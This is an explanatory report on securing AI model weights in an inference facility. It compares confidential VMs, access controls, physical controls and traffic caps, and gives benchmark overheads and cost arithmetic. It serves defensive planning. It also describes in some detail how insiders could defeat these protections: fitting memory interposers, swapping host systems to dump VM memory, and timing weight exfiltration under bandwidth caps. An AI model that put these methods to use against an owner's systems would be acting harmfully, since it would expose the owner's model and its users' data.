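The owner can already buy Intel processors with cryptographic integrity and memory modules that resist BadRAM. AMD also sometimes patches attacks that it excludes from its threat model. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD places a physical attack on its security processor outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but it released mitigations anyway, including one for the EPYC 7003 series in December 2025. The owner should install such updates, though they don't add freshness to main memory.

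Preventing both TEE.fail and DDRop would require encryption whose output changes even when the data doesn't, and a way to confirm that memory holds the latest version of the data. Chuang and colleagues say that providing stronger guarantees for large memories needs further research. *SecDDR* (2022) is one proposal for providing them.

If the processor and the memory modules numbered and authenticated every message between them, as a confidential VM and an NVIDIA GPU already do over PCIe, the processor could detect a missing write.

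Neither vendor has announced a server processor with this protection. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists Intel's planned additions to TDX: trusted connections to devices, encryption that resists quantum computers, and better attestation. The list does not include memory freshness, and Intel has given no dates for the additions.

AMD is developing chips with a built-in layer that detects physical tampering and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, these are Versal adaptive chips, not EPYC server processors, and samples are due in the second half of 2027. The layer protects the chip itself, so an EPYC version might not detect an interposer on the memory connection.

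## What does confidential computing cost to run?

Confidential mode usually reduces an inference service's throughput, the amount of text it produces per second, by 1% to 8% when the software is tuned for it. With ordinary software, published losses range from about 4% to more than half. The example facility would need about 30 to several hundred extra GPUs to maintain its output. It would also need engineers to build and run the attestation and key service.

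### Results on processors and single GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 model in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) on Intel server processors without GPUs. On a single processor, TDX added 5.5% to 10.7% overhead compared with a server that used no virtual machines. An ordinary virtual machine added 1.8% to 5.4%, so the protection itself accounted for only part of TDX's overhead. SGX added 4.8% to 6.2%.

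TDX added 12% to 24% overhead when the work ran across two processors, partly because the hardware encrypts all data that passes between them. The 70-billion-weight model needs two processors because it doesn't fit in the memory of one.

They also ran the smallest model on one H100 GPU in confidential mode and lost 4.4% to 7.5% of throughput. The loss shrank with longer prompts or larger batches (more requests processed together). The server had an AMD EPYC processor, so the result probably reflects SEV-SNP, whereas the other GPU studies discussed here used TDX.

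Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on the same type of GPU. They sent requests at a fixed rate to two models on a rented Google Cloud server:

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 10 | 5 |
| Increase in time to the first piece of the answer | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| Throughput without confidential mode (tokens per second) | 1,459 | 994 |
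| Throughput with confidential mode (tokens per second) | 1,239 | 820 |
| Throughput loss | 15.0% | 17.5% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower throughput, measured with confidential computing on. Those percentages are the extra capacity an owner would need, not the share of output lost.

Wang and colleagues then raised the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stopped growing. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary server reached 1.01 at 40. At 32 simultaneous requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. An owner who tested only at low load would miss these differences and might buy too few servers.

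Results for the same model can also differ widely. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) measured throughput overheads of 35% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 under TDX. Verma and Drean (2026) reported an overhead of 8% for that model on one H200 in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services. *EnclaveX* used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens each, which makes confidential mode look worse but may not explain the whole gap. The inference software can affect overhead as much as the hardware does.

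### Where does the time go?

Confidential computing barely slows GPU arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Yin and Wang work for Phala, another confidential computing company. Most of the slowdown comes from sending data between the CPU and the GPU through encrypted channels.

#### Commands

The main processor controls the GPU by sending it many small commands. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that each command took about 3.5 microseconds on an ordinary B200 server and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their company, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in confidential computing.

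They tested a 9-billion-weight model on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. Each step of the model produces one token for every request in the batch, and here it took about 185 commands:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose from 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode to 6.8 with it, so the server lost about a third of its throughput.

The extra 2.2 milliseconds per step hardly depends on how much work the GPU does, so the throughput losses shrink with larger batches and longer prompts. If a larger batch or model made an ordinary step last 20 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce throughput by only about 10%.

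It may also explain why Wang's team found a larger loss with the bigger model, while Verma and Drean found a smaller one (8% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-weight one). Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so the GPU does less arithmetic in each step than the model's size suggests. Yin and Wang likewise measured losses of 25% to 28% with mixture-of-experts models on a B300, but 13% to 14% with models that use all their weights.

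Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times.

#### Reading back each token

After every step, the inference program copies the new tokens from the GPU to main memory. Normally it prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode it often has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle.

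In Asad and Grunseid's tests on one B200, this reduced throughput by 34% to 39% with the standard version of SGLang, another open-source inference program. They moved the copying to a separate thread so that the main program no longer waited for it. Together with other changes, this reduced the loss to less than 1% in most single-GPU tests. Those tests used a different, larger model, so part of the improvement comes from the change of model.

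#### Loading the model

Yin and Wang found that confidential mode cut the speed of copying data to a B300 from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, each GPU in the example would receive its 125 gigabytes of weights in 11 seconds instead of just over two, if all eight GPUs could load at once.

The delay hardly matters for a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks. A server that switched models every minute would spend about 18% of its time loading in confidential mode, compared with 4% without it. According to Wang and colleagues, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that ordinary GPUs switched models faster and had higher throughput than confidential ones.

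Poorly suited software can make a model load far more slowly than the hardware requires. With confidential mode on, Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model in 287 seconds using the default program and in 8.4 seconds using one they wrote for confidential GPUs.

Some services also move the stored calculations from a paused conversation to main memory, then return them to the GPU when the user replies. In a test of this, the time to the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The example owner would do better to keep this data on the GPU when it fits.

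#### Disks, networks and the hypervisor

A confidential VM still needs the hypervisor to reach disks and networks. Switching to the hypervisor and passing data through shared memory both take extra time. Mishra puts the overhead of SEV-SNP at 2% to 8% for work that mainly uses the processor and memory, and at up to 60% for programs with heavy network traffic, but doesn't give a source for these figures. Prompts and answers are small, so the example service should be near the lower end once the model has loaded.

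### Do the results hold for eight GPUs?

A result from one GPU is a poor guide to the example facility, where every copy of the model needs eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that the extra delay for each command rose from about 12 microseconds with one B200 to about 31 in an eight-GPU group. The GPUs also constantly exchange intermediate results, which adds further delay.

Verma and Drean measured an added delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange over NVLink on Blackwell GPUs. Hopper had nearly the same delay even though its NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so encryption can't be the main cause. They attribute the delay to NVIDIA's firmware, which they could not inspect.

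In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also have to add up their partial results themselves. On an ordinary server, the switch that connects the GPUs can do this, but a confidential Blackwell system doesn't give the switch access to unencrypted data.

Even so, tuned software can keep the total loss small. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on a B300 server, using a version of SGLang with improvements for confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of the 14 combinations it tested did that well. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the server's GPUs the model used.

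Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on similarly modified software. For prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, they lost about 3% with eight B200s and 1.5% with four. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs reached 14%. The GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. An owner whose service mostly sorts documents or gives one-line answers should therefore expect a larger loss than the figures for long answers.

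Standard vLLM did much worse. When Verma and Drean used it to run Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, throughput fell by 30% to 57%, and it fell least under heavy load. For a busy server, they suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell.

These three eight-GPU tests all used TDX. None of the studies measured eight Blackwell GPUs with SEV-SNP, so an owner with AMD servers would have to run its own test. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which AMD's and Intel's overheads were close, but that work did not test a large model on several GPUs. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" without giving figures.

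### How many extra GPUs would the example need?

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction o, N GPUs produce only as much as N × (1 − o) ordinary ones. To restore the original output, the owner needs N / (1 − o) GPUs in total, so the number of extra GPUs is:

N × o / (1 − o)

For 1,000 GPUs and a loss of 4%, this is 1,000 × 0.04 / 0.96, or about 42. The owner has to buy whole servers of eight, which raises the cost slightly:

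| Throughput loss | Comparable result | Extra GPUs | Extra servers | Cost at $30,000 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Eight B200s, tuned software, long answers | 31 | 4 | $1.0 million |
| 4% | One H100, large batches and long prompts | 42 | 6 | $1.4 million |
| 8% | One H100, small batches and short prompts | 87 | 11 | $2.6 million |
| 17.5% | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 212 | 27 | $6.5 million |
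| 30% | Eight B300s, standard vLLM, heavy load | 429 | 54 | $13.0 million |

The price is approximate and comes from Chrapek and colleagues, who gave it in 2025 for an H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory. The example requires GPUs with more memory, and the price excludes the rest of the server, networking and electricity, so a current quotation would be a better basis for an owner's estimate. The percentages are more reliable than the dollar amounts. At a loss of 4%, the owner needs 4.2% more GPUs whatever they cost, and at a loss of 8%, the owner needs 8.7% more.

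The table also shows that better software would save 43 servers, or about $10 million in GPUs alone, if it reduced the loss from 30% to 8%. That saving would pay for a lot of engineering. However, the owner would have to include the modified inference program in the approved image, so the reviewers would have more code to check.

Owners with spare capacity may not have to replace all they lose. If the example facility never uses more than 80% of its GPUs, it could absorb an 8% loss without buying more, although answers would take somewhat longer. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, where requests arrived too slowly to push the server to its limit, confidential mode reduced throughput by only 1.1%.

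The owner could also run small models without GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues found that running the 7-billion-weight model on a rented confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as running it on a processor with TDX. The processor's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. A trillion-weight model would be far too slow on ordinary processors.

### What do the benchmarks leave out?

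#### Building the attestation and key service

A benchmark starts only after someone has built the image, the boot checks and the key service and made them work together.

VentureBeat reports that in a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation and 75% faced a skills shortage. Only 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production, while another 57% were running pilots. The Consortium promotes the technology, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. But the figures cover all confidential computing, not just AI on an owner's premises.

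Engineering costs don't rise in proportion to the number of servers. Suppose the work takes four engineers a year at $250,000 each (invented figures), or $1 million. That is $8,000 per server in the example facility, but $100,000 each for an owner with ten servers. For a small owner, engineering may cost much more than the lost throughput.

#### Patches and restarts

Every security update requires each server to restart and attest again. Mishra advises planning for this "from day one". Attestation is quick, and Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for the processor and one GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine.

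If the example owner updated all 125 servers every month and each update took a server out of service for an hour, it would lose about 0.14% of its capacity over the year. Staff time for tracking and testing the updates probably costs more.

If the owner does without live migration, administrators can't move a running VM off a server that needs repair. They have to stop sending the VM new requests, let it finish the current ones and then shut it down. This matters little in the example facility, but it would be a bigger problem for a service with one server or long-running jobs.

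#### Finding faults

Confidential mode makes performance problems harder to investigate. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's tools no longer record what the GPU is doing and that the usual GPU timers are unreliable. Engineers can still measure total throughput and follow activity on the CPU.

The unreliable timers can also slow the service. Some inference software times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest, so wrong timings can make it choose a slower one. NVIDIA addressed this by using a different clock on the GPU.

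The example owner could keep one server in ordinary mode for debugging, but the real weights would be unprotected there. Debugging with a smaller model and invented prompts would be safer, although some faults might appear only with the real model under real traffic.

#### When the key service refuses

A mistake in the release policy can stop servers from restarting, just as a failure of the key service can. If someone enters the wrong measurement during an update and the staff restart all 125 servers together, the whole service stays down until someone corrects the policy. Restarting one server first lets the staff notice the mistake while losing 0.8% of capacity.

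Requiring two people to approve a policy change can prolong such an outage. The owner needs two qualified people on call at all hours, or it will be tempted to create an emergency account that can bypass the rule. It also needs a second copy of the key service, secured as carefully as the first. The performance studies did not measure how often key release fails, so the owner should measure this in a pilot.

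#### Less choice of hardware and software

Confidential computing also limits what the owner can buy and run. For eight-GPU Hopper servers, NVIDIA listed two supported hypervisors, Microsoft's Hyper-V for Azure and the open-source KVM. NVIDIA supported Ubuntu 25.04 on AMD servers and Ubuntu 24.04 with patches on Intel servers. An owner that uses another hypervisor or operating system would have to switch to a supported one and retrain its administrators.

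Confidential computing slows models further when they span several servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement in which data moved between confidential GPU servers at 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential mode. They warn that encrypting the network can add up to 90% overhead. An owner may therefore need to buy GPUs with more memory so that each copy of the model fits on one server.

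Replacing older GPUs is the largest expense. NVIDIA's A100, the generation before Hopper, has no confidential mode. If the example facility's 1,000 GPUs were A100s, the owner would have to replace all of them before it could protect the model properly. At $30,000 each, the new GPUs would cost $30 million, more than ten times the cost of making up for an 8% loss.

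## How do physical and access controls compare, and what should an owner buy first?

Most owners should buy access controls first, then physical controls, and only then consider confidential VMs. Access controls limit what staff accounts can do, and physical controls limit who can touch the machines. Together they constrain all five staff roles and need no extra GPUs, while confidential VMs mainly constrain the host administrator. A frontier developer needs all three because its attackers may include states.

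### Access controls

#### Time-limited privileges

Administrators often have root permanently. With time-limited privileges, they instead request it for a named server and a stated purpose, and the system withdraws it after a set period, such as an hour. RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access to sensitive systems at SL3 and above, SL3 being its first security level aimed at insiders.

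This limits the damage from a stolen account, because the thief could no longer use it to get into all 125 servers at any time. It protects less against a patient rogue administrator, who can wait for a real fault, give a truthful reason for the request and dump the server's memory during the approved hour. They could also leave behind a program that keeps running after their access ends.

#### Two-person approval

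With two-person approval, the system holds a sensitive command or change until a second person approves it. RAND requires this at SL3 for updates to sensitive code and warns against features that let someone force a change through. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a secret between two people, so that neither can carry out the operation alone even if the approval software fails.

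An insider can get around the rule with an accomplice, or with a colleague who approves requests without reading them. The insider can also use an emergency account or control the machine that runs the approval system.

#### Hosts with no interactive login

An owner can install a host system that has no command line and no remote login. It accepts only a short list of requests, such as starting an approved virtual machine or reporting a temperature. Adding to the list requires a new, signed version of the host software.

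An administrator of such a host cannot run virsh dump. This gives much of a confidential VM's protection against ordinary snooping, without slowing the model. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding environments on systems with direct access to the weights, and RAND calls for stripped-down operating systems on sensitive machines at SL4.

The weakness is that the host's own software enforces the limits. An administrator who controls the baseboard management controller may be able to restart the server with a different host system, start the usual inference VM on it and read the VM's memory once the weights have loaded. The key service won't detect this unless it checks which host system the server started. Whoever signs the host software could also add a command that dumps the VM's memory. Staff still have to repair broken servers, so there will usually be a maintenance mode that gives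 someone root access again.

#### Logs held by another team

Each host can send a record of logins and commands to a machine that the host administrators don't run. RAND asks for append-only logs at SL2 and for hardware protection of the logs at SL4, such as a one-way data link.

Logs deter and detect theft but don't prevent it, and someone has to read them. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for months before it searched them. An insider may also stop the logging program first, so a server that suddenly stops sending logs should trigger an alarm. Other insiders may disguise a theft as maintenance or work through the management controller, which the host's log may not cover.

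RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open, but acknowledges that many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

### How much time does a traffic cap buy?

The weights are much larger than anything else a thief might want, and a cap on outbound traffic exploits this. Suppose the example facility can send no more than 100 megabits per second to the outside world. The 1-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it takes:

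8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At 100 gigabits per second, the same theft would take 80 seconds. With the cap, it would take most of a day, so whoever watches the network has time to notice a link running at full capacity and cut it.

A thief could finish sooner by taking a smaller copy. RAND says a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight may still work well, which in the example would halve the file and cut the time to 11 hours. Some models might be dangerous even if only a quarter of the weights leaked, and copying a quarter of the compressed file would take less than three hours. RAND advises owners to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the original file, which would leave the owner in this example about two hours.

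The cap also has to apply to the facility as a whole. If each of the 125 servers had its own allowance of 100 megabits per second, a thief could steal the model in 11 minutes by sending a different piece from each. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that weights can also leave through the networks used to manage the servers. The owner has to cap those networks too, and somebody other than the host administrators should control the equipment that enforces the caps.

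#### Slow leaks

A patient thief could use 1% of the allowance, which would be hard to notice among users' answers, and take the whole model in 93 days.

RAND addresses this by limiting total volume. At SL3, one of its options lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as their combined output stays below, for example, 1% of the model's size per year. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the data leaving the protected area over all continuous connections, for example to 5% of the model's size per year. For the example model, 5% is 50 gigabytes, so taking the whole file would require 20 years, or two with RAND's tenfold discount.

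The example service could not operate under that limit. At about four bytes of text per token, 50 gigabytes a year is around 400 tokens per second for the entire facility. Wang and colleagues got more than 1,400 from a single H100 running a small model. Thiergart and colleagues say that a hardware cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise the owner needs other controls. A busy public service doesn't meet that condition, though an internal research server might.

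Some of the experts RAND consulted thought bandwidth caps were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to that work. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different facilities. The example owner can use the looser limit of 100 megabits per second, but needs someone to investigate unusual traffic below that limit.

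#### Prompts and keys

No practical bandwidth cap protects small secrets. At 100 megabits per second, sending a 2-kilobyte prompt takes 0.16 milliseconds and sending a 32-byte key takes about 3 microseconds. A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key. The cap slows the theft of the encrypted weights only if the thief sends them over the network instead of carrying them out on a drive.

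### Physical controls

#### Cages and two-person entry

A cage is a locked enclosure around the racks, and its door can require two authorised people to identify themselves before it opens. At SL3, RAND asks for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers. At SL4, no individual or pair should be able to reach the protected machines without further approval.

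Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in the secure area at all times and a continuous escort for everyone without the highest internal clearance. The entrances have interlocking doors to stop a second person from slipping in behind the first.

Two-person entry stops a technician from working alone with a server. It fails if the two conspire or the second person isn't paying attention. The second person also needs to know what the inside of a server should look like, because someone who has never seen a memory module won't recognise an interposer underneath one.

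#### Cameras and tamper seals

Cameras record who opened which rack and when. They are most useful if another team keeps the footage and compares it with the maintenance schedule. Even then, a technician who fits an interposer during an approved memory replacement may look exactly like one who only replaces the memory.

Tamper seals are numbered stickers or wires that break when someone opens a server. A broken seal or an unfamiliar number shows that someone opened the server, but not what they did inside. A technician can break a seal during a genuine repair and put on a new one afterwards, or steal spare seals. Someone outside the hardware team should therefore keep the spares and the list of numbers, and check the server before resealing it.

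#### Hardware inventory

An inventory lists the serial number and location of every processor, GPU, memory module and drive. Regularly checking the servers against it reveals missing drives and substituted parts. This check can miss an interposer, which may be invisible to the server's software, so someone also has to inspect the hardware by eye.

RAND suggests searching thoroughly for unauthorised devices about once a month at SL3. Thiergart and colleagues go further and call for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical testing.

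#### Storage media

Someone with a portable drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second could copy the example model in 17 minutes, regardless of the network cap. The owner can disable unused ports, ban personal devices from the server room and destroy failed drives on site. At SL4, RAND recommends removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and banning phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines.

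The person who replaces failed drives has a good excuse for carrying one out of the room. The owner therefore has to track each drive from delivery to destruction, with a second person as witness. Encrypting the drives also makes a stolen one much less useful, provided the thief can't get the key.

#### Published costs

Few prices for these controls are published. RAND expects an SL3 company to have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of its staff, whichever is larger. At the $250,000 per engineer assumed earlier, 24 people would cost $6 million a year. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale data centres at RAND's top level would require tens of billions of dollars. Neither figure helps an owner price a cage or an approval system, so the owner needs quotations for those.

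### What do the standards leave out?

An owner can't take all of these requirements from a single standard. Guo and Tomlinson ask for extensive logging, final human approval of critical actions and "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and request, including those inside the network. They also mention rate limits on the gateways of some high-security facilities. But their draft doesn't cover buildings or staff, and they say that AI data centres lack established standards and best practices.

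FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines widely used frameworks including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53. It concludes that they work well in the settings they were written for, but that AI training isn't one of them. Its criticisms include:

- The standards underestimate the management network. Someone who takes over the management controllers or the software that assigns work can spread from one server to the whole cluster.
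- They give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A stolen checkpoint is a working copy of the model at that stage.
- They assume monitoring tools that may not keep up with the traffic inside an AI cluster.
- They rarely ask for enough protection against electromagnetic emissions outside classified facilities.

The analysis covers data centres that have one owner and one tenant, like the example facility, but are used for training. The second and third criticisms matter less at the example facility, because its inference service creates no training checkpoints and each server holds a complete model. The first applies fully, because the same controllers run inference servers. FAI advises owners to isolate and monitor the management network and to treat it as one of their most sensitive systems. It recommends starting with NIST's existing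 controls for high-impact systems and adding whatever AI requires.

Thiergart and colleagues take this approach in a draft written as additions to SP 800-53. It has the strictest physical security requirements of these documents, but it prohibits all connections to outside networks. The draft permits internal use of a model, but a service that answers customers over the internet can't comply with it as written.

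RAND's report covers access, buildings and staff together, so it is the best starting point for the example owner, but some of its limits suit much larger companies. At SL3, it allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to use an isolated network with direct access and 20 to make copies. The example facility has only 20 people in the five roles, so these limits would exclude nobody. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access, while others saw no need for such cuts. The report came out before researchers built interposers for under $1,000, so an owner should adopt early the hardware inspections that RAND reserves for higher security levels.

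### Which controls stop which attacks?

The table compares five attacks by a lone insider. "Strong" means the insider would probably need an unpublished flaw or an accomplice. "Partial" means the controls block the easy methods but leave a known way around them. The ratings are judgements for a system with current firmware and an owner who enforces the rules.

The "Confidential VMs alone" option includes attestation and key release, but one person can change the release policy, and anyone with a badge can open a server.

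| Attack | Access controls alone | Confidential VMs alone | Both | Both plus physical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory read | Partial: no login or permanent root, but a replaced host system restores access | Strong: the host gets ciphertext or a fixed pattern | Strong: the insider needs host access and a working flaw | Strong: taps on the memory also become harder |
| Software image swapped | Partial: two people approve images, but control of the host can bypass them | Strong: the measurement changes and the key service refuses | Strong: a second person also reviews each approved image | Strong: forging the measurement with an interposer becomes harder |
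| Key policy edited | Partial: a second person must agree, but root on the key server may bypass this | None: the key service obeys the new policy | Strong: two people approve, and a confidential VM can shield the key service from its host | Strong: locked racks also protect the key server |
| Interposer fitted | None: the memory is unencrypted, so a tap yields readable data | None: published attacks get past the encryption | Partial: the insider needs approved host access as well as a rack key | Strong: a second person watches and inspectors look for added boards |
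| Weights leaked by approved software | Partial: reviewers may catch the leak, and a traffic cap slows it | None: the hardware protects the leaking program too | Partial: only reviewed code gets the key, but reviewers can miss things | Partial: drives are harder to remove, but the network remains |

Confidential VMs are the best defense against the two attacks that host administrators can most easily carry out, but they do nothing about the other three. Access controls help with four of the five attacks, but an administrator with root on the host can undermine most of those controls. Confidential VMs close that gap, and two-person approval protects the key policy that the VMs depend on.

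None of the combinations is strong against a leak in approved software, so the owner still depends on careful review of the image.

### When is a control worth its cost?

An owner should add a control when:

Δp × L > C

Here Δp is the reduction in the yearly probability of theft, L is the loss from a theft and C is the control's yearly cost. Δp has to be relative to the protection the owner already has, because otherwise two controls that stop the same thief would both be counted in full.

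#### The example facility

We assume that a theft of the weights would cost the owner $200 million. RAND cites a similar amount for training Google's Gemini Ultra, but training cost is only a rough guide to the loss, because the owner still has the model after a theft but loses sales and its lead over competitors.

If each of the 20 people in the five roles has a 0.25% chance per year of stealing the model, or of losing control of an account to someone who does, the yearly risk is about 1% for each role and 5% in total. The 0.25% is Nevo's assumed 2% per person, spread over eight years.

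The owner adds three sets of controls in this order:

1. Access controls halve the risk from every role and cost $1 million a year, the price of four engineers. The total risk falls from 5% to 2.5%, which is worth $5 million a year.
2. Physical controls remove 80% of the remaining 0.5% risk from hardware technicians and cost $500,000 a year. The total falls to 2.1%, which is worth $800,000.
3. Confidential VMs remove 80% of the remaining 0.5% risk from host administrators. The total falls to 1.7%, which is also worth $800,000.

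The confidential VMs cost about $860,000 a year. That includes $360,000 for six extra servers' worth of GPUs to make up for a 4% throughput loss, $250,000 for the initial engineering, and $250,000 for one engineer to maintain the system. The GPU and initial engineering amounts are annual shares of costs spread over four years.

On these figures, access controls are clearly worthwhile, physical controls probably are, and confidential VMs are worth slightly less than they cost. If the owner had bought confidential VMs first, the VMs would have appeared to be worth $1.6 million, almost twice their cost, because they would have removed 80% of a 1% risk. A supplier that compares its product with an unprotected server will tend to overstate the benefit in this way.

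#### Changing the assumptions

Small changes reverse the result for confidential VMs:

- If a theft would cost $1 billion, they are worth $4 million a year.
- If each person's yearly risk is 0.025% instead of 0.25%, they are worth only $80,000.
- If hosts with no login already stop 90% of thefts by host administrators, confidential VMs are worth $160,000.
- If the facility has enough spare capacity to need no extra GPUs, they cost $500,000 and pay for themselves.
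- If untuned software causes a 30% throughput loss, they cost about $3.7 million and don't.

The yearly probability of theft matters most because an owner has almost no way to measure it. The loss affects the result just as much, but the owner can estimate it from its revenue and plans, and can measure the cost in a pilot. Three publicly documented leaks don't give a rate, so the assumed probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

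It may be easier to start with how much confidential VMs must reduce the risk of theft to justify their cost. If they cost $860,000 and a theft would cost $200 million, they must reduce the yearly probability of theft by 0.43 percentage points. The owner can then judge whether they would prevent about one theft every 230 years. If a theft would cost $1 billion, preventing one about every 1,160 years would be enough.

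The calculation covers only the weights. An owner that handles medical records or other sensitive prompts should add the expected loss from prompt theft. This can make confidential VMs the better choice, since a traffic cap does not protect prompts.

The rule also counts only the owner's losses. Nevo and IAPS both argue that AI companies underinvest in security because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others. If a theft would cost the owner $200 million and everyone else $2 billion, the rule counts only one eleventh of the benefit of preventing it. For a dangerous model, that is a good reason for governments to set minimum requirements.

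### What should a small site buy first?

Suppose a company has ten servers, five people who run everything and a model whose theft would cost it $10 million. At the same yearly risk per person, the expected loss is about $125,000 a year. A control that halves this is worth about $62,000, so the company should begin with settings and equipment it already has:

1. Find every copy of the weights, delete the unnecessary ones and encrypt the rest. RAND notes that a less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system.
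2. Give each person a separate account with a hardware security key, and replace permanent root with time-limited access. Put the management controllers on their own network.
3. Send logs to someone outside the group, such as an external monitoring service.
4. Lock the racks, seal the servers, point a camera at them and control drives from delivery to destruction.
5. Require two people for changes to the software image and key policy, and cap outbound traffic.
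6. Consider hosts with no interactive login when replacing the host software anyway.

#### The case against confidential VMs

At this site, confidential VMs would cost about $435,000 a year: $60,000 for one extra server's GPUs, $250,000 for the initial engineering and $125,000 for half an engineer's time. That is more than three times the expected loss from all theft, so they would not pay for themselves even if they prevented every theft.

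They would also protect a five-person company less than a large one, because the host administrator may also sign the software image, edit the key policy and hold the key to the rack. That person doesn't need to attack the processor, because they can approve a malicious image or fit an interposer. The company could separate these jobs only by hiring people, and most of the benefit would then come from the separation.

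A site that runs an openly published model without changes has no secret weights to protect. SEV-SNP and TDX add complexity that creates new ways for the service to fail, and a team of five may struggle to follow firmware advisories closely enough to keep the protection working.

This argument is convincing for a small site that runs its own model with its own staff. It is weaker if an outside contractor administers the hosts, because the company can then keep control of the image and key policy. It fails if customers or the model's developer require confidential computing, or if a leak of users' data would cost far more than the model. A supplier's finished product could reduce the engineering cost, though the company would still need to check who controls the keys.

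### What should a frontier developer buy first?

A frontier developer should start with the same basic controls, but must plan the rest before those are finished. RAND generally advises completing one security level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for companies that must reach several levels within a few years. Those companies should start early on measures that take a long time. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features in AI processors take years to develop, and IAPS says that including security in a new data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

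A sensible order would be:

1. Centralise the weights, remove permanent access, require two-person approval and put logs and key release under separate teams. At the same time, specify confidential-computing support in every new hardware order.
2. Secure the building with two-person entry, control of storage media and inspections after repairs. Cap outbound traffic in hardware wherever the amount of legitimate output allows it.
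3. Run inference in confidential VMs with attested GPUs, first on a few servers and then throughout the service.
4. Work with hardware suppliers on protection against physical attacks, and plan facilities that could meet RAND's highest level.

Physical controls come before confidential VMs because a state can recruit a technician to install an interposer, which defeats the hardware's protection. The engineering for the third step may take a year, so the developer can begin it during the first step.

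The cost of confidential VMs grows with the number of GPUs. Making up for a 4% throughput loss on 100,000 GPUs takes about 4,200 more, which cost $125 million at $30,000 each, or $31 million a year over four years. If a theft would cost $5 billion, confidential VMs have to reduce its yearly probability by about 0.6 percentage points to break even. That reduction is plausible for a company that expects repeated attempts by well-funded intelligence agencies, some of which will involve an administrator's account.

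The last step is too expensive for most companies to take alone. Nevo proposes that the US government first fund small, highly secure facilities that run models but don't train them. Engineers could test the designs there before anyone commits to a full-scale data centre, and the facilities could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after it was trained.
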